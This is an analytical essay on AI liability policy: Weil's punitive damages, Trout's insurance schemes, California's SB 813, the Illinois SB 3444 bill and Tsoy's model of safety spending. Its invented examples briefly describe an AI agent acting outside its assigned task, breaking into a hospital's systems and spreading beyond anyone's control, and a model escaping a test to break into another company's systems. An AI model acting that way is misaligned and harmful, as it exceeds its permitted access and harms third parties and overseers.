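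An insurance mandate for the few leading developers also needs a threshold, and companies may design around it. Reactors below 100 megawatts are outside Price-Anderson's shared layer. A plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would need no more than $74m of private cover, although together they would produce as much electricity as some large reactors. An AI rule based on computing power could similarly encourage developers to train several models just below the threshold.

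### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, relies more on courts. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two main gaps in current American law: victims have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award large punitive damages. Weil would apply strict liability to frontier AI, and *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing it to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which already carry strict liability. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which Weil would also call for compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

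Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes a way to hold developers liable for risking disasters so large that nobody could pay for them or nobody would be left to sue. If a smaller accident showed that a developer had also risked such a disaster, the court would add punitive damages based on the disaster's expected cost.

In an invented example, a developer with $50bn of assets plans to release an AI agent that manages computer networks. A $100m safeguard would stop the agent from acting outside its assigned task. Without the safeguard, there is a 10% chance that the agent breaks into a hospital's systems and does $50m of harm, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that it spreads beyond anyone's control and does $5tn of harm.

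Nobody could collect $4.95tn of the larger sum. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, that is $495m of expected harm that the developer can ignore. A court would hear the hospital case only one time in ten, so it would need to award ten times that amount in punitive damages, or $4.95bn.

| What the developer expects to pay without the control | Ordinary strict liability | Weil's proposal |
|---|---|---|
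| Compensation in the hospital case | $5m | $5m |
| Loss of all its assets in a catastrophe | $5m | $5m |
| Punitive damages in the hospital case | $0 | $495m |
| Total | $10m | $505m |

Under ordinary strict liability, the developer would not spend $100m on the control to save $10m, but it clearly would spend the money under Weil's proposal. A start-up with $500m would still skip the control, because it could lose only $500m in the hospital case, or $50m on average. The proposal therefore needs compulsory insurance. An insurer that had to pay the full award would charge far more for an agent without the control, or refuse to cover it.

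The developer might instead find a cheap way to prevent only the kind of accident that reaches court. A $20m filter might keep the agent out of hospitals without reducing the risk of the catastrophe. If the award depended only on the hospital accident, the developer would buy the filter and skip the control. To prevent this, Weil would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk.

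In the example, the filter fails that test, so the court would add nothing. The developer would no longer gain financially by removing the warning sign, but it would have no reason to buy the control. The proposal therefore works only for catastrophes that share a cause with smaller accidents.

The award also depends heavily on the jury's guess at the chance of catastrophe. If the guess were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the punitive damages would rise to $49.5bn. American constitutional law is another obstacle. The award in the example is 99 times the compensation, far above the one-to-one limit that Tesla wants in the Miami case, and it would punish the developer mainly for risks to people outside the lawsuit, which juries are not allowed to do. Some states, including California and New York, do not let insurers pay punitive damages, so the compulsory policies would need a change in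 the law there.

Weil and Trout both want strict liability. Trout's further reason is that courts often judge negligence by what is normal in an industry, so a single insurer covering every developer could save money by keeping normal practice lax. But Trout would limit developers' liability, much as Price-Anderson does, to make it easier to insure. Weil would have insurance start only after a developer had lost all its own assets, which keeps more of the developer's money at risk.

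### The government as insurer of last resort

Courts could impose Weil's punitive damages only after a warning accident, which might never happen. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed charging developers in advance instead. The government would promise to cover losses too large for private insurers and charge every developer a mandatory fee based on risk. In the example above, the fee for releasing the agent without the control would be about $495m, whether or not the agent ever broke into a hospital.

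A panel of experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate the risk. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method in which people also predict how others will answer. It rewards people whose answers turn out to be more common than the group predicted. This could encourage honest experts to give their own view when they might otherwise repeat the majority's. It would help less if most of the experts worked for companies that wanted a low fee and agreed on what to say.

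A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to compensate, so the fee would in that case be a tax on risk. Trout suggests spending the money on safety.

Governments have a poor record of setting such prices. Trout acknowledges that American flood insurance has struggled with pricing, and that Price-Anderson and the federal terrorism insurance programme charge roughly flat rates. A flat fee, like a flat premium, would give a developer no reason to buy the control. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a system based on Price-Anderson for AI more broadly, including AI in health care and cars. The case is weaker for cars, where insurers already sell cover.

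### How far a reactor resembles an AI model

| | Power reactor | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | One licensed site | Many computers, often in customers' products |
| Who would share the losses | Owners of 95 reactors | A handful of competing developers |
| How quickly it changes | Over years | Over months |
| Testing for disasters | Mostly calculation and simulation | Cheap attacks on the working system |
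| Stopping it | The owner shuts it down | The developer can withdraw a hosted model, but not downloaded copies |

The small number of developers makes an inspection programme easier to fund jointly. If five of them shared the $9.5bn bill equally, each would owe $1.9bn and gain a fifth of the benefit from any programme. The $2m programme in the earlier example would save each of them $0.95m, so three could split the cost and each save more than they spent. But the developers are direct rivals, and they would have to let one another's engineers look for weaknesses in unreleased models. Competition law is a limited barrier because American insurers are exempt from much of it, though the mutual still could not arbitrarily keep a new competitor out.

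### Pricing an accident that has never happened

Insurers had little accident data on early reactors either. A 1981 study of their premiums found that they assumed about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report had estimated one per 20,000. Trout cites a 1992 review of actual events that found the insurers' estimate was closer. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and insurers add a margin for uncertainty, so their high estimate may have reflected caution as much as insight.

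Insurers are worse at pricing risks they have not thought about. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5bn. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover then rose more than 275-fold. Trout concludes that insurers price catastrophes fairly well when they know they are covering them, so he wants the mandate to name the risks.

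AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests that, as a cheap first step, the government could give insurers detailed scenarios of AI disasters and ask what each would cost them. The terrorism insurance programme already does this with scenarios such as a cyberattack on cloud computing. This would give better estimates of the damage, but would not show how likely a scenario was or which developer was most likely to cause it.

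Trout quotes a more doubtful view from Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), that insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that make companies safer. He replies that even crude premiums, based on how widely a company's models are used, would discourage excessive use. In Shavell's terms, such premiums would reduce activity but not improve care. An insurer could still refuse cover to a developer that lacked basic safeguards, as cyber insurers do with customers that don't use multi-factor authentication.

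Under Weil's proposal, a jury would make the same estimates after an accident. An insurer would then have to predict both the risk and the jury's estimate of it.

### Proving which model did it

Radiation from a damaged reactor has an obvious source, and the Act already specifies who is liable. After a catastrophic cyberattack, investigators may not know whether the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one. Even under strict liability, victims would have to prove that a particular developer's model caused the harm. This would be very hard if the attacker had used three companies' models along with ordinary hacking tools.

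Neither plan fully solves the problem of unclear causation. Trout accepts that insurance works poorly in such cases, because the insurer pays only if its customer is liable. A mutual that covered every major developer would reduce the problem, since it could pay victims first and divide the cost among its members later, but it would still need to know that one of them was responsible. Punitive damages could make the problem worse, because a developer has much more reason to dispute causation when $5bn is at stake instead of $50m.

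### Harms larger than any fund

Trout estimates that the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost about $10bn worldwide and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16tn. A $2bn policy would have covered about a fifth of the NotPetya losses and about 1/8,000 of the US pandemic losses. For the most extreme risks, Trout and colleagues suggest combining a mutual insurer owned by AI developers with government backstops and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs.

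Trout's better argument is that the policy's main purpose is to make someone look for the danger. An insurer with $2bn at stake will also want to prevent a $2tn accident. But it loses the same $2bn whether a disaster costs $10bn or $2tn, so it has no financial reason to pay for measures that would only limit the damage to the lower figure. Price-Anderson's cap has the same weakness. Weil's punitive damages and Trout's government fee are based on the full harm, as long as someone can estimate it.

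### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one that its developer lets people download and run themselves. The developer can't see how they use it, so an insurer would struggle to base a premium on use. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, and a developer that discovered a danger could not recall the copies they had downloaded.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by their AI models, including open-weight releases. If several developers had worked on a model, victims could claim the full amount from any one of them, and the developers would then divide the cost according to how much each had contributed to the harm.

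Suppose a frontier developer releases a model, a smaller company modifies it, and the result does $10bn of harm. Under joint and several liability, if each caused half the harm and the smaller company had only $100m, the frontier developer would pay the other $9.9bn. It would have a strong reason to test what others could turn its model into, and perhaps not to release it at all. Withholding the model might prevent a disaster, but researchers and small companies would lose a useful model even when the risk was low. A developer abroad with no American assets could ignore the rule unless other countries adopted it too.

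The bill also applies strict liability only after a catastrophe. Unlike Weil's proposal, it would not raise the cost of a near miss, and it would do little to deter a developer too small to pay.

### What legislatures have done

As of early December 2026, no legislature appears to have adopted compulsory catastrophe insurance for frontier AI developers, and there is no clear sign that any is seriously considering it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff note that it does not focus on liability, unlike an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. A bipartisan bill in Congress would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

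In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability deals directly with the central problem, in reply to scholars who think it should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Legislators seem closer to those scholars' view, and some want to reduce developers' liability.

An Illinois bill introduced in February 2026 would protect frontier developers from civil liability for some catastrophes, including those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people. *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported it. The official summary, *SB3444* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), refers to requirements for safety protocols and transparency reports. Nuclear companies also got protection from the largest claims, but in return Congress made sure victims would have a fund to claim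 from.

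## Licensed private regulators and legal protection for compliant AI developers

Governments could also license private companies to check how safely AI developers work. In one proposal, every developer would have to hire such a company. In another, developers who chose to hire one would be protected from some lawsuits. California considered this voluntary arrangement in 2025 but removed the legal protection before passing the law.

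### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) argues that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI. Industry has the skill, but if it writes the standards, voters lose control over choices such as how much risk to accept. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies their plan would regulate.

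Hadfield and Clark would have the government set only the outcome, for example a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would license several private regulators that could show they can achieve that outcome, and each carmaker would have to hire one. The private regulator might demand driving data, search it for risky behaviour and require software changes. The government would compare accident rates across the fleets each regulator oversees, and could suspend or revoke a regulator's licence. In an earlier version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Hadfield and Clark distinguish this from self-regulation because the government decides what the industry has to achieve.

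Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, so they would have a reason to invest in better inspection tools. They could also work across borders. A regulator that audits training data might get a licence in Canada and Japan but not in a country that trusts only tests of the finished product.

Hadfield and Clark describe how the system might reduce the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon:

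1. The government sets a date by which developers must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses.
2. A group of experts licenses companies whose tests give high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins.
3. Each developer chooses one of the companies and pays it.
4. The experts keep re-examining the companies' methods and make the licensing test more precise as they learn.

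Results are much harder to measure in this example than in the one about cars. A government can count car accidents, but years could pass without a biological attack whether a red-teaming company was careless or excellent. The experts would have to judge the companies' methods, the kind of technical work that Hadfield and Clark say governments do badly.

Frontier AI may also have too few developers to support a competitive market of private regulators. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three companies would not be enough, since each regulator needs several customers and has to fear losing them. Licensed private regulation seems better suited to fields with many companies and measurable accidents.

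### Ball's exchange of certification for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) builds on this idea but makes participation voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies, which would publish safety standards and audit each participating developer once a year. Nobody could sue a certified developer for harm that other people caused by misusing its model.

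If a criminal used a certified chatbot to defraud pensioners, the pensioners could sue the criminal but not the developer, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, so a company would remain liable if its model escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. Ball excludes self-driving cars and robots because existing law seems reasonably suited to them.

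Ball objects to using lawsuits against misuse for several reasons. Lawsuits pass a far smaller share of their money to victims than the federal scheme for vaccine injuries, which passes on an estimated 85%. Lawyers tend to sue whoever has the most money, which will often be the model developer. Courts also consider whether a harm was foreseeable, and almost any misuse of a general-purpose intelligence is foreseeable. Ball thinks AI developers should have protection similar to that of telephone companies, which do not pay for frauds that people commit by phone.

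The vaccine comparison supports a different policy, because the vaccine scheme pays victims. Ball's plan has no fund, so the pensioners would get nothing if the criminal had spent the money. The telephone comparison is also only partly convincing. A phone company can't prevent a fraudulent call without listening in, whereas a developer can train its model to refuse some requests and can often monitor its use. Ball does point out that many industries with this protection are heavily regulated, and the private bodies are meant to regulate AI.

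### How California's SB 813 lost its legal protection

State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill SB 813 began as a stronger version of the same exchange. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the certifiers.

| Version | What certification would do in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeat the claim, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| May 2025 | Make the court presume that the developer took reasonable care, unless evidence showed otherwise |
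| January 2026 | Nothing specified |
| Law signed in September 2026 | Nothing by itself, but an audit counts as relevant evidence |

The first version of California's SB 813 protected both the developer of a certified product and businesses that used it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The certifier might lose its designation, but the bill provided no other penalty.

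Technology companies and lawyers for injured people both opposed the bill. The Consumer Attorneys of California said a company could already tell a jury it had followed a good standard, and so did not need a special defence. The state's Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were too vague. The committee approved the bill by 10 votes to 0 after McNerney agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption that protected only developers.

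By January 2026 the bill no longer contained the presumption either, judging by the list of provisions in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). TechNet, an industry group that had opposed the bill from the start, now complained that it "lacks clear incentives".

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". These organizations may charge the companies they assess, but the payment cannot depend on the result. No developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit, a developer's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is close to how the Consumer Attorneys described existing law. Newsom also signed a bill that creates a registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported.

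Developers therefore gain little from an audit. It may impress a jury or a customer, and insurers could make it more valuable by considering audits when they decide whom to cover, as Trout and colleagues recommend. But an audit that found a fault the developer never fixed would help a victim's case against the developer, so a company with doubts about its product might prefer not to have one.

### Bills that reduce or extend liability

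Some other bills would give developers legal protection in return for documents instead of an inspection. One is SB 3444, the OpenAI-supported Illinois bill on catastrophes. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers when doctors and other professionals make mistakes while using the developers' products. A developer would have to publish technical information about its model, and would lose the protection if it had been reckless.

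Publication costs little and could help a doctor decide when to trust a program. But a developer that had disclosed a weakness would have less legal reason to fix it.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, goes in the opposite direction. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law for defective designs and inadequate warnings. It would also stop developers from using contracts to unreasonably limit their liability, as many now try to do. In injury cases, the Act might change little in states whose courts already treat software as a product, but in other states it would settle whether AI systems are products.

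State transparency laws, such as California's law on frontier AI and a similar New York law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, don't directly change the rules for lawsuits, but they could affect lawsuits indirectly. If a developer published a promise to run a test and then skipped it, a victim could use the promise as evidence of carelessness. That gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

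A California law in force since January 2026 also bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described the bill as a response to worries that existing law might not cope with AI.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Ordinary lawsuits over injuries |
|---|---|---|
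| California's SB 813 | Law, with criteria due by 2028 | Continue, with audits as evidence |
| California's transparency law | In force | Continue |
| New York's transparency law | In force from January 2027 | Continue |
| Illinois's SB 3444 | No sign that it has passed | Blocked for some catastrophes |
| RISE Act | No sign that it has passed | Blocked for some professional uses |
| AI LEAD Act | No sign that it has passed | Extended by a federal right to sue |
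| June 2026 House draft | No sign that it has passed | Probably continue |

Federal bills that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their supporters will have to introduce them again.

### The draft that would displace state laws

An earlier attempt in Congress to freeze state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal from a budget bill. That December, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some of these laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them.

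On June 4, 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats in the House released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use AI. Representative Lori Trahan, who helped write the draft, says in a document that frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would become federal standards, which state attorneys general could help enforce.

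The draft would require frontier developers with more than $500m in annual revenue to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the leading developers would face audits twice a year. The maximum fine is $1m a day, or $365m over a year, which could ruin a company just above the revenue threshold but would cost one with $50bn in revenue less than 1% of it.

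Ordinary lawsuits would probably continue under the draft, because a general rule against negligence does not specifically regulate AI development. A developer might cite the Supreme Court's reasoning about approved medical devices, that a verdict against a design is itself a state requirement, but the word "specifically" in the draft makes that argument weak. A state law that imposed strict liability only on frontier developers would be much more likely to be preempted.

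Safety groups objected that the draft would stop states from going further than Congress, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, Tech Times reported. The bipartisan House bill on audits and transparency reports followed in July and is based on the draft, according to the Washington Examiner.

### How competition affects safety spending

AI companies have some reason to spend money on safety even without a regulator. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency loses money or customers, and the supplier is not liable.

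The supplier first decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. An agency's cost for each sale, before it pays for the model, is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the supplier uses, and k is the amount the agency adds. ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the supplier's data carry over to the agency's work. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a, the extra cost of unsafe behaviour is b, and β measures how quickly more data reduce that extra cost.

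A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which lets it take customers from its rivals. The agency counts all of this as a gain, but part of it is only a transfer from other agencies. Competing agencies therefore spend more on safety than they would if they agreed to maximise their joint profits. For example, with five agencies, moderately similar services (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that each agency aims for about 53% more safety data than it would under such an agreement.

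With more competitors, each agency makes fewer sales and has less to gain from lower costs, so adding competitors does not necessarily make AI safer. On the same assumptions, each of five agencies would aim for about 17% less safety data than each of two.

The supplier may spend too little on safety training, because the training benefits every agency but the supplier bargains with each one separately and gets only part of that benefit back in fees. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the supplier to do more, but nothing in the bargaining makes them do so.

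Tsoy compares three ways for a government to increase safety spending. Audits can enforce a minimum standard for the supplier or the agencies. This never reduces total safety spending in the model, but a very strict standard could drive the supplier out of the market or persuade agencies to give up AI. Fines for accidents also increase spending but reduce profits, so fewer companies may adopt the technology. Subsidies increase both spending and profits at public expense. They work best when given to the agencies if the agencies are already adding safety training, and to the supplier otherwise.

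Protection from lawsuits has the opposite effect to a fine, because it reduces b. If lawsuits made up half of b in the example, protecting the agencies from them would cut the safety data they aim for by about 29%. Protecting only the supplier would do less damage, since the agencies would still pay more for a safer model. This is one reason to prefer Ball's plan to the first version of SB 813, which would have protected both. The advantage is lost when a criminal gets the model directly from the developer, because there is no liable business between them to demand a safer one.

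The model leaves out catastrophes and assumes perfect enforcement, which private regulators may fail to provide.

### Would developers choose the mildest regulator?

The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that certifiers competing for customers would lower their standards. Boeing's experience with employees who certified its aircraft for the government shows that certifiers can face strong pressure to lower standards even when they don't compete with each other.

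Hadfield and Clark would have the government revoke the licences of private regulators that fail to achieve the required outcomes. They note that the government would have to watch only a few regulators instead of perhaps 1,000 companies, and that regulators would have a reason to report rivals that cheat. Under Ball's proposal, if a private regulator lost its licence, every developer it had certified would lose legal protection. This should discourage developers from choosing a regulator with a reputation for leniency.

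In an invented example, complying with a strict regulator costs a developer $100m a year, and complying with a mild one costs $40m. Legal protection is worth $200m a year to the developer. The mild regulator has five customers, each with a 3% chance per year of an accident bad enough for the regulator to lose its licence. The strict regulator's customers have no such accidents.

If each developer lost a year's protection only after its own accident, choosing the mild regulator would cost it $6m a year on average and save it $60m. Under Ball's rule, an accident at any of the five would remove the protection. The chance of that is about 14%, which raises the average cost to $28m. This is a much stronger deterrent, but the cost is still less than the $60m saving, so the developer still chooses the mild regulator. With these numbers, the protection would have to be worth about $425m a year to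 change that choice.

The government also has to be willing to revoke a private regulator's licence. If one regulator had certified every leading developer, revoking its licence would expose them all to lawsuits at once, and officials might be reluctant to do it. Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting each regulator's market share and making it easy for developers to switch regulators. A limit would help, but easy switching would also make it easier for developers to move to a more lenient regulator.

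Revoking a certifier's authority does not help people who have already been injured. Under the first version of SB 813, a product certified on the day of the injury kept its legal protection even if the state was already trying to revoke that authority.

### Would protection stop developers from exceeding the standard?

Suppose a certified developer could spend $5m more than the standard requires and prevent $12m of expected harm to other people. It has a financial reason to do so only if it expects to pay for at least 42% of that harm. The shares in the table are invented.

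| Effect of certification in court | Share of harm the developer expects to pay | What the $5m saves it | Does it spend the money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | $7.2m | Yes |
| Relevant evidence | 50% | $6m | Yes |
| Presumption of reasonable care | 30% | $3.6m | No |
| Complete protection | 0% | $0 | No |

A presumption preserves some of the incentive, and it preserves more when victims can rebut it more easily. Under SB 813, any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption would have rebutted it. A victim with a good expert might have produced such evidence, so the developer's share could have been closer to 50%. A presumption that only overwhelming evidence could rebut would protect the developer almost completely.

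Ball's exception for gross negligence would apply to a developer that ignored an obvious danger, but rarely to one that skipped the $5m precaution, because failing to exceed an approved standard is ordinary negligence at most. His exception is still better than the one for intentional misconduct in the first version of SB 813. The Judiciary Committee pointed out that the earlier exception would have given businesses a reason not to examine a certified product, since nobody could then show they had known of a danger.

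Ball also suggests giving complete protection only below a threshold, such as $500m of property damage. Above it, the developer would have only a presumption of reasonable care or no protection. This would keep some incentive to prevent the worst accidents, if the developer could pay for the damage. The Illinois bill instead removes liability for some of the largest disasters and leaves it in place for smaller ones.

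Serious accidents with medical devices seem to have fallen after some manufacturers lost a compliance defence, which gives some support to the worry that complete protection weakens the incentive to prevent harm. A regulator could make up for this by requiring more safety work. But if certification is voluntary, it can't require work that costs developers more than the protection is worth to them. A developer that values its protection at $200m a year would refuse a standard that added $250m to its costs, even if the extra work would prevent $1bn of harm.
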